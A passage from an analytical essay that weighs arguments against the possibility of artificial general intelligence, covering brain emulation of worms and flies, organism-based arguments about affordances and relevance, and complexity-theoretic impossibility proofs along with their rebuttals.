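Engineers have often built things before they understood them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the analysis from which thermodynamics grew. Rapaport also observes that Landgrebe and Smith themselves treat steam engines as partly beyond mathematical analysis, and that people built them anyway.

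The comparison with flight is not quite fair, because aircraft designers have a theory of lift and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. But early designers relied heavily on experiments. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about two hundred small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and used the measurements to design their aircraft.

In their reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith write that people can engineer a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But a few pages later they say that a machine needs some scheme for testing it, which need not be mathematical. They give the example of tyres, claiming that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car or an aeroplane. Engineers do have formulas for tyre friction, but they get them by fitting curves to test results. The example still shows that careful testing can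 take the place of a theory, which is hard to reconcile with the principle behind B1.

Neural networks are a more important case. Because training sets their parameters, even the designers usually have to run a network to find out what it will do. Writing about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, Landgrebe himself described the design of such networks as "like alchemy", with designers trying combinations of data and architecture until something works. Landgrebe and Smith admire AlphaFold, though they say it does worse on proteins from families whose structures nobody has determined.

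They answer that a trained network is still a mathematical model and a logic system. In October they called such networks "huge implicit models". They accept that language models capture part of a complex system; for example, the syntax these models produce is mostly correct.

If an implicit model counts, B1 survives, but it then requires only that some program produce human behaviour. Nobody has to write down, or even understand, equations for that behaviour. To rule out AGI, B2 must then mean that no training procedure will ever find such a program, and the arguments from changing distributions and novelty do not establish that. The many obstacles to describing a brain in equations by hand are real, but they are no longer relevant.

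### What counts as a machine

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, agree with Landgrebe and Smith that digital computers can run only mathematical functions, that such functions can't reproduce all of human intelligence, and that nobody will engineer a complete emulation of a brain. But they suspect that Landgrebe and Smith's thesis depends on defining machines narrowly, as things whose outputs the engineers know and intend and whose behaviour a mathematical model can predict. If machines are predictable by definition and intelligence is not, the conclusion that no machine is intelligent follows from the definition alone.

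To test this idea, Schulz and Hastings imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings. Its engineers learn to work with carbon compounds and eventually make microscopic, bacteria-like devices that copy themselves. Some of these drift through space in frozen matter, reach the Earth and evolve into human beings, so intelligent beings descend from artefacts that nobody designed to be intelligent. Schulz and Hastings think this very improbable, but they see no contradiction in it.

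They propose defining a machine as a material thing that has specialised parts and a purpose, and that is either an artefact or evolved from one. By that definition, the people in the story are machines. They also cite a real experiment, DishBrain, as a sign that the distinction between engineering and nature is becoming less clear. In that experiment, published in 2022, about 800,000 living brain cells in a dish learned to play the video game Pong.

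Landgrebe and Smith replied that the definition attributed to them appears nowhere in their book. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan and make to behave in an intended way, though it doesn't always do so. They dismissed evolving machines as close to science fiction, because engineers design a machine with a fixed set of possible states, which an evolving organism doesn't have.

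Landgrebe and Smith are right that the story gives no practical route to AGI, and it doesn't support the case for AGI in software on an ordinary computer. But evolution is still a problem for their argument, because it produced human intelligence by varying organisms and keeping what worked, without anyone having a model of the result. They accept this but deny that people could set up a similar process, arguing that no one can model evolution mathematically. This again assumes that people must model a process before they can use it, yet farmers were breeding better wheat and dogs thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

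### The argument from physics

Another challenge to the impossibility thesis starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object. The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could follow. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. As Landgrebe and Smith state it, a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist in a finite form. Ordinary Turing machines cannot simulate quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

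The argument then has three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system that starts in state ψ(0) is in state ψ(t) = U(t)ψ(0) at time t, with U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ). Here H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and all the interactions within it, and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes. So nothing rules out simulating a brain in principle.

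Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They also think modern physics gives it little support, because its models are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that the principle is a conjecture, but the best-known gaps in physics concern things like black holes and the first moments of the universe, and there is little sign that they affect living tissue. Landgrebe and Smith also have the heavier burden of proof, because AGI may be possible even if the principle is unproven, and the lack of a proof is not enough to show that AGI is impossible.

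Their more serious objection is that the argument takes H and the starting state as given. For a brain, that includes the quantum state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles mentioned earlier. Nobody could even write such a state down, because describing just 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would not need to write the numbers out, but somebody would still have to prepare it in the right state.

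This is a convincing reason to think that nobody will copy a living brain particle by particle, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody will build an intelligent machine. A brain's quantum state changes constantly as its molecules move, and the body replaces most of the brain's proteins within weeks, yet people keep their intelligence and memories. An enormous number of different states must therefore be good enough for intelligence, and an engineer would need to find only one arrangement that works, perhaps one with far fewer parts.

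Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only a single course of events in a non-ergodic system. That is true, but a human brain doesn't predict an open environment either. If engineers connected an exact simulation to cameras, microphones and limbs, it would respond to new events as the simulated person would, and so meet the second half of their definition of AGI.

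Landgrebe and Smith are materialists (they call their position "nomological monism") and deny only that people can obtain the models, so the physical argument doesn't directly contradict them even if it succeeds. If the principle is true, some program would behave as a human brain does, and the remaining disagreement is over whether people can find that program or another generally intelligent one.

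### The worm in software

People who want to copy brains usually try to reproduce neurons rather than particles. Zanichelli and colleagues use Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 definition, under which an emulation reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough.

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, no one has a complete working emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also connects detailed models of 136 neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, so that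 movement affects what the worm senses. This simulated worm wriggles towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, but it doesn't learn, sleep or look for a mate.

Progress has been slow partly because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what matters. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act between neurons with no direct connection, and none of the simulations includes them. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring.

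Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a network on recordings of worm neurons. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms and could predict activity for about twenty steps of 0.7 seconds each. They estimated that predicting 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. The obstacle is a shortage of data, which doesn't show that prediction is mathematically impossible.

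### The fly in software

The fruit fly has provided more encouraging results. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons, each of them very simple. A neuron's voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input

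so it drifts back towards a resting value V₀ at a speed set by τ. If the input pushes V past a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The effect of one neuron on another is the number of synapses between them, times a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition, times a constant w that is the same for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues had to fit only w. They chose it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum rate.

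They then stimulated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. It has no spontaneous activity, no direct electrical junctions between neurons, almost no chemical modulation and only crude neurons, so many biological details didn't matter for these predictions. But most of the predictions concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits are well studied, and the same simplifications might not work for courtship or learning.

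In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model, activity spreads through the model, and the program reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Those signals steer a simulated body made by another group. Eon chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative". The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

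*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon's brain model contributes little to the simulated fly's behavior. The model in effect issues commands such as "go forward", and a controller that can already walk moves the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and Eon's model includes none of them. A short list of rules (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

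Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues connected a simulation of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network linking the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the resulting "sphinx" walked like a fly. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. The experiment is also a small counterexample to the idea that only a copy of the original nervous system can produce the original behaviour.

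In June 2026 *Nature* published a more complete map, covering the fly's entire nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map suggests that local circuits throughout the body help control behaviour. Emulating only the brain may therefore leave out part of what produces the fly's behaviour.

### The distance to a human brain

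A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to the McGovern Institute, more than 100 trillion connections. The largest piece that anyone has mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for a worm to about $100 for young zebrafish in recent work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish.

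With money and better microscopes, researchers could eventually solve the mapping problem, since they can slice and image dead tissue as slowly as they like. Recording a living brain is harder. No one has yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines what it does, and then to infer the behaviour of human neurons from maps alone, but nobody knows whether this will work.

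Landgrebe and Smith therefore have good grounds to doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain soon. But the companies that make today's most capable AI systems are not trying to emulate one. They train networks on text, images and tasks, without a map of anyone's brain, and A2 gives no independent reason to think this approach must fail.

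## Arguments from the nature of living organisms

A machine that doesn't copy the brain might still fall short of human intelligence because it isn't alive. Biologists and philosophers have argued this in several ways, variously concluding that machines lack life, that they lack consciousness, or that they will never be as generally competent as people. Only the last conclusion would rule out AGI as Landgrebe and Smith define it.

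### Instinct, drive and will

Landgrebe and Smith call the intelligence that people share with the higher animals basic or primal. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they explain that a crow can solve a problem it has never met, but always to serve an inborn need to survive and reproduce in the kind of environment its ancestors lived in. People also have "objectifying" intelligence, the capacity for abstract thought in propositions. It lets them plan and build things like submarines, and so live where evolution did not prepare them to live.

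On their view, machines can't match even an insect. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter measures the intelligence of an agent π by the reward it can expect in many environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the reward that π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. Landgrebe and Smith object that an animal actively chooses what to look at, and that rewards in nature don't come as a series that can be added up. They prefer a standard from the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that sense changing surroundings well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction".

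Taken literally, this makes staying alive part of intelligence. A machine that outperformed every human professional would fail the test if it couldn't look after itself and reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a machine with the intelligence of an ant would be highly useful if people could set its goals, so even they don't think a useful machine needs goals of its own.

Landgrebe and Smith think that organisms have a will and machines don't. Organisms are driven systems, and people experience this in every waking moment as being moved from one state to the next. But being driven isn't enough for having a will, because a hurricane is driven and wants nothing. In October, they described all of inanimate nature as complex, so complexity doesn't distinguish living things from lifeless ones either.

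Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines could have a will on the basis of premise B2. They also take a will to imply consciousness, as they indicate in a reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard. If it does, an unconscious machine has no will by definition, but it may still pursue an objective very effectively. A chess program, for example, defends its king without wishing to win. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith credit the psychologist Steven Pinker with the "crucial distinction between intelligence and motivation". By that distinction, a machine with no motives of its own could still be intelligent.

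### The uses of an engine block

A more detailed argument comes from Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. It relies on the idea of an affordance, a term the psychologist James Gibson introduced for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. The argument runs roughly as follows:

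1. An organism constantly makes and repairs its own parts. Some things therefore help it and others harm it, so things matter to it and it has goals.
2. The uses of an object depend on the user's goals, abilities and circumstances. These keep changing, so nobody can list all the uses in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm works deductively within a fixed "ontology", the stock of objects, properties and operations that its design allows for.
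4. So an algorithm can't discover a use that wasn't already implicit in its ontology.
5. General intelligence requires such discoveries, so no algorithm can fully achieve it.

A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out that the block can crack coconuts if it already had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. But nothing about the block's use as a paperweight would lead the program to this other use.

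The second step is convincing, since nobody in 1900 could have listed everything people now do with a paper clip. The third and fourth are less convincing. Turing's universal machine has one fixed table of rules, yet it can run any program written on its tape, including programs nobody had thought of when the table was drawn up. Roli and colleagues could reply that all these behaviours were implicit in the machine from the start, but "implicit" then covers far too much. The set of all English texts of up to a thousand characters is finite and never changes, and it includes a description of every use of an engine block that anyone will ever describe in so few words. A program that can print any of these texts needs a way to pick out the sensible ones, rather than a larger space of options, and the argument doesn't show that a program couldn't learn to do this.

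People also work with fixed equipment. A retina has a handful of types of light-sensitive cell, and a person acts by contracting the same few hundred muscles. When someone first cracks a coconut on an engine block, they are using these same cells and muscles in a new combination.

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They answer that designers still choose the data and the function that training maximises, so the ontology is predefined, though implicitly. The training objective is indeed predefined, but an objective such as predicting the next word doesn't refer to engine blocks or coconuts, or limit a model to the uses its designers had in mind.

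Psychologists already had a test for this ability that asks people for unusual uses of common objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave it to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human answers matched or beat theirs. Some of the chatbots' answers may have come from texts on the internet, which describe many unusual uses for such objects. Yufei Tian and colleagues set a harder test, with more than 1,600 practical problems that required unusual uses of objects. People did well in familiar situations, while language models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. The models had a weaker grasp of the physical world than people do, but they weren't limited to a list of standard uses.

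Roli and colleagues also argue that new ideas in mathematics come from insight, not from algorithms. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. Mathematical discovery may feel like that, but AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, so either algorithms can produce insights or major proofs don't require them.

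### Robots and evolved circuits

Giving the program a body doesn't help, according to Roli and colleagues. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But they argue that it would have no way to know that this matters and that having nudged the block to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and only the last is rewarded, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer.

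Engineers call this serious problem sparse reward. They can reduce it by also rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar situations, or by having programs compete. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained simulated players in hide-and-seek over many millions of games, without directly rewarding them for handling objects. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away, and eventually the seekers learned to ride on top of a moving box, which the researchers had not expected.

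Roli and colleagues would probably say that the simulator's physics already contained box-riding, as they say of similar surprises in artificial life. An experiment with real hardware avoids this objection. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variations and keeps the best, to connect transistors into a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of the winning circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the signal itself, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The program only scored the output and had no representation of radio waves or aerials, so these possibilities came from the physical world.

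*Emergence of Organisms* describes a similar but imaginary case, in which a floor-sweeping robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit bumps in the floor near the robot's charging sockets, so the robot reaches them faster. The dent is useful whether or not the robot's program has any concept of dents. Roli and colleagues might reply that these uses arose through accident and selection, without the machine understanding them. That is right, but they argued that an algorithm couldn't find such uses at all.

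### Whether goals need a metabolism

The first step of the argument traces goals back to self-maintenance. In a living cell, enzymes speed up the reactions that supply the cell with energy and materials, which the cell uses to make more enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) conclude that true internal motivation can come only from this precariousness. They say that an organism acts on its own behalf, whereas a machine's purposes are imposed from outside.

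This account plausibly explains how goals first arose on Earth, but it is less plausible as an account of what goals require now. A honeybee dies after stinging a mammal, and people go on hunger strike or choose to have no children. If a medical advance made someone immortal, she would presumably still want to finish her novel. Organisms also didn't choose their most basic goals. Natural selection gave them hunger and fear, much as an engineer gives a program its objective. Unlike evolution, the engineer has a purpose in mind, but it is hard to see why that should make the program worse at finding food or proving theorems.

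Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that language models do have such a history, in the gigabytes of parameters that training has shaped. The commenter is correct, since models with different training give different answers to the same prompt.

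Roli and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves in the 2022 paper. A sophisticated algorithm might imitate an agent so well that no experiment could tell them apart, and their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but an imitation that no experiment could detect would cope with the world as well as a real agent. They also allow that AI may acquire "quite impressive and general abilities", and they compare the limits of algorithms to Gödel's theorem, noting that number theory still works for most problems. Their argument is strong evidence that today's computers lack the self-maintaining organisation of living things, but it does little to show that this limits what machines can do.

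### Relevance realization

Jaeger and colleagues extend the argument by asking how an organism decides what to pay attention to. They say that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a "large world", where clear signals are rare and almost anything might turn out to matter. What does matter depends on the organism. To a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is a thick syrup it must drill through, whereas a porpoise barely notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body. They call the process of turning an ill-defined situation into a problem definite enough to solve "relevance realization".

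They argue that no algorithm could fully capture this process. An algorithm can only search for a solution within a defined set of options. Choosing that set requires knowing which features of the situation are relevant, and if another algorithm chooses it, that algorithm also needs a defined set of options, and so on without end. Organisms do act, so they must settle what is relevant without relying only on algorithms.

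Dreyfus raised much the same problem in the 1960s about programs with long lists of facts. The regress is real if every choice of what to consider requires a further search, but not every choice has to. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things because evolution wired it to, without first searching through possible definitions of food. Training can do something similar for a network. In a language model, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight to give earlier words when processing each word in a sentence. Training adjusts that computation until the weights are useful, without anyone supplying a list of relevant features. Jaeger and colleagues regard training as a frame that comes from outside, but the frog's frame also came from outside, through evolution.

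The way they think organisms escape the regress isn't obviously beyond a computer either. They say organisms play competing strategies against each other and keep what works, a process they compare to natural selection. They think this process is non-computational because an organism's goals, actions and affordances continually reshape one another. But computers routinely solve systems of equations in which every unknown depends on all the others. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen drew a diagram of the circular organisation of a living cell, and Roli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have modelled it with a recursive program. They maintain that any given model will always fail to capture some of an organism's behaviour. But a machine could match people's competence without reproducing every behaviour of any organism, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic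 relevance realization, though only superficially.

Jaeger and colleagues extend the conclusion to consciousness, which they suggest may have evolved as a way of handling relevance in more complex situations. Yet they hold that even a bacterium has goals without needing consciousness, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think that a will requires consciousness. If Jaeger and colleagues are right about bacteria, a lack of consciousness in machines would not show that they lack goals. Their argument counts against machine consciousness only if consciousness requires the self-maintaining organisation of a living thing, which the regress argument doesn't establish.

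### Evolution inside a computer

People might also try to let intelligence evolve in a machine instead of designing it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model evolution, and that nobody can emulate the early humans and their relatives in whom intelligence evolved. The second objection rules out reproducing human evolution faithfully, but a new process of variation and selection wouldn't have to do that.

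Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that no one could deduce how life will evolve from a mathematical theory based on sets, because no one can define the set of all affordances. They may well be right, but Bird and Layzell did not need to deduce the outcome of an evolutionary process in order to run it.

Biologists have been doing this in software for decades. In 1990 Thomas Ray started a virtual world called Tierra with a single program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself with occasional errors. Before long, parasites that Ray had not written appeared. They were only 45 instructions long, and had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Roli and colleagues object that such worlds have always stopped becoming more complex after a while, and that they never produce anything beyond what was implicit in their premises. The first point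 fairly describes the record and is the best evidence on their side. The second is nearly impossible to test, because one can call anything a program does implicit in its premises.

In a more recent experiment, from 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google started with only random strings of code. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program and split it again. Although nothing in the set-up rewarded copying, programs that copied themselves often emerged and took over. These replicators are nowhere near intelligent, and nobody knows whether richer worlds and more computing power would keep such a process going or whether it would stall as Tierra did.

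## Attempts to prove that human-level learning is intractable

Evolution in software and training are both searches through possible programs. If finding a generally intelligent program took more steps than any computer could ever perform, AGI would be possible in principle but not in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present what they regard as a proof that this is true of human-like AI. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof that training will never find the program, so this one would greatly strengthen premise B2 if it worked.

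Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size n of its input. They usually count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᶜ steps for some fixed c. The class P contains the yes/no problems with such an algorithm. Exponential functions grow much faster than polynomials. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about forty trillion years.

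NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution was to find. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true or y is false or z is true". Checking one choice is quick, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard. Most experts believe, but nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

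### The combinatorial explosion

Sceptics were using this kind of argument before the theory was well developed. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI for the government body that funded British science. He argued that the number of combinations a program must consider grows so fast that it cancels out any gain from faster computers. In chess, for example, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs a computer about 35 times as fast to look one move further ahead. The computer scientist Michael Rabin put the argument more precisely in 1974.

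Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, revived it for the discovery of mathematical proofs. In outline, they argue:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of the general problem (does this statement follow from these axioms?) accurately measures how hard that is.
2. The general problem has very high complexity. For the usual axioms of mathematics, no algorithm solves it at all, just as none solves the halting problem.
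3. No computer that people can build and use will decide arbitrary cases of such a problem.

They conclude that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions. The successes they knew of came from brute-force search and concerned statements that a single finite example can establish, and they expected the same of foreseeable results. But in November 2026 an AI system found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of their examples of an open question. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about every whole number, so it could not be proved by checking individual cases.

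The second and third premises are still true. The first is the weak point, as Dean and Naibo themselves recognized. The questions that mathematicians choose to work on may be easier than arbitrary ones, just as a special test can check whether a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is prime much faster than is possible for arbitrary numbers. Human mathematicians can't decide arbitrary statements either. The essayist Gwern objects more broadly that arguments of this type ignore extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. For example, a chess program doesn't have to examine every line of play to beat a person who examines far fewer.

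### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and her colleagues apply complexity theory to learning. Unlike Penrose, they grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so they accept that some program behaves as people do. They ask whether an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, could find such a program by machine learning under unrealistically good conditions. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

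They represent each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as another string of bits. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might display in situation s. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as she has time for from a distribution D, which represents human behaviour. The problem they call AI-by-Learning is then as follows. Given a number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

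Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The functions δ and ε only have to be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If a quarter of all behaviours would pass as human and n is 100, a success rate of 25.01% could be enough, which is only 0.01 percentage points better than guessing.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues start from a theorem about a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives a number k and samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The computer must determine which is true. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022),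 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that learning programs in this sense is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different.

The rest is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K = k, and give M the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
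4. If a perfect program exists, each run has a probability of at least δ of producing a program that is noticeably better than a coin toss. After 10/δ runs, the probability that every run has failed is at most e⁻¹⁰, or less than one in 20,000.
5. If no program of length k beats a coin toss, none of M's programs will do noticeably better on a large enough test.
6. The test scores therefore reveal, almost certainly, which case is true. All this takes only polynomial time, so M would provide a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

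The contradiction depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can solve NP-hard problems (NP ⊄ BPP). Like P ≠ NP, this assumption is widely believed but unproved, and it is at least as strong.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests. They also argue that engineers couldn't get round the problem by having machines learn language, reasoning and other capacities separately. If the parts could be learned and combined efficiently, that would be an efficient way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

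### Human behaviour and arbitrary behaviour

Within weeks, Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto pointed out a gap at step 2 of the proof. The proof assumes that M can learn from samples of human behaviour, but then gives it samples from any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. The assumption doesn't imply that M will work on those. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that the reduction is valid only if AI-by-Learning means learning from any such distribution, which building an AGI doesn't require.

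Given its assumption, the proof establishes that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. For example, someone with a secret key can easily produce pairs of messages and their encrypted versions, but if the cipher is good, no efficient method will learn from those pairs how to encrypt the next message. To support their conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to show that every efficient method fails on one particular distribution, the human one.

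Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network whose five best guesses included the right label about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses. Yet if we read "situation" as "photograph" and "behaviour" as "label", the proof would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Every step still holds, because no step uses any fact about people.

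A defender could fairly object that success on ImageNet, a collection of fixed size, doesn't refute a claim of intractability, which concerns how the effort grows as inputs get larger. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this objection. The task is to learn whether an image is, on average, brighter or darker than a fixed shade of grey. A program can learn this from a few examples by comparing averages, and the method works for images of any size. The proof would apply equally well to this task, so it can't show that a particular task is hard.

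Van Rooij and her colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes easier if the data include the person's written working. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this failure is uninteresting because another person without the key couldn't predict it either.

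Guerzhoy sees two deeper barriers to any proof of this type. First, a reduction needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. Such behaviour is highly structured (people mostly speak in grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves), and a proof would have to show that learning it is hard despite this structure. Second, every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. A method whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that such a method exists, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

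In 2026, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published a version of his rebuttal. In an article from the same year, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that "cannot scale", though much of their case doesn't depend on the theorem. Radboud University, where both work, reports that they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. They are right that a good prediction is not an explanation, which matters for psychologists who use language models as theories of the mind. But a machine that could cope with the human world would be an AGI even if it explained nothing about people.

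Children also pose a difficulty for the theorem. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and her colleagues grant, a child's brain is a computer that learns human behaviour from a limited number of examples in a few years. At least one learning method therefore works on the human distribution, at the problem size that matters. Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that evolution gave children the right inductive bias and that finding this bias is the intractable part, but then evolution must have found it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that anyone who believes both that P ≠ NP and that no physical process can tractably produce beings with human language must regard our existence as an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. Doubting that producing such beings is intractable is easier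 still, since nobody has proved it. However, evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success doesn't show that engineers will find a suitable bias soon.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s, shows why inductive bias matters. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) states that all induction algorithms perform equally "under uniform distribution over induction problems". People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that no general learner can exist.

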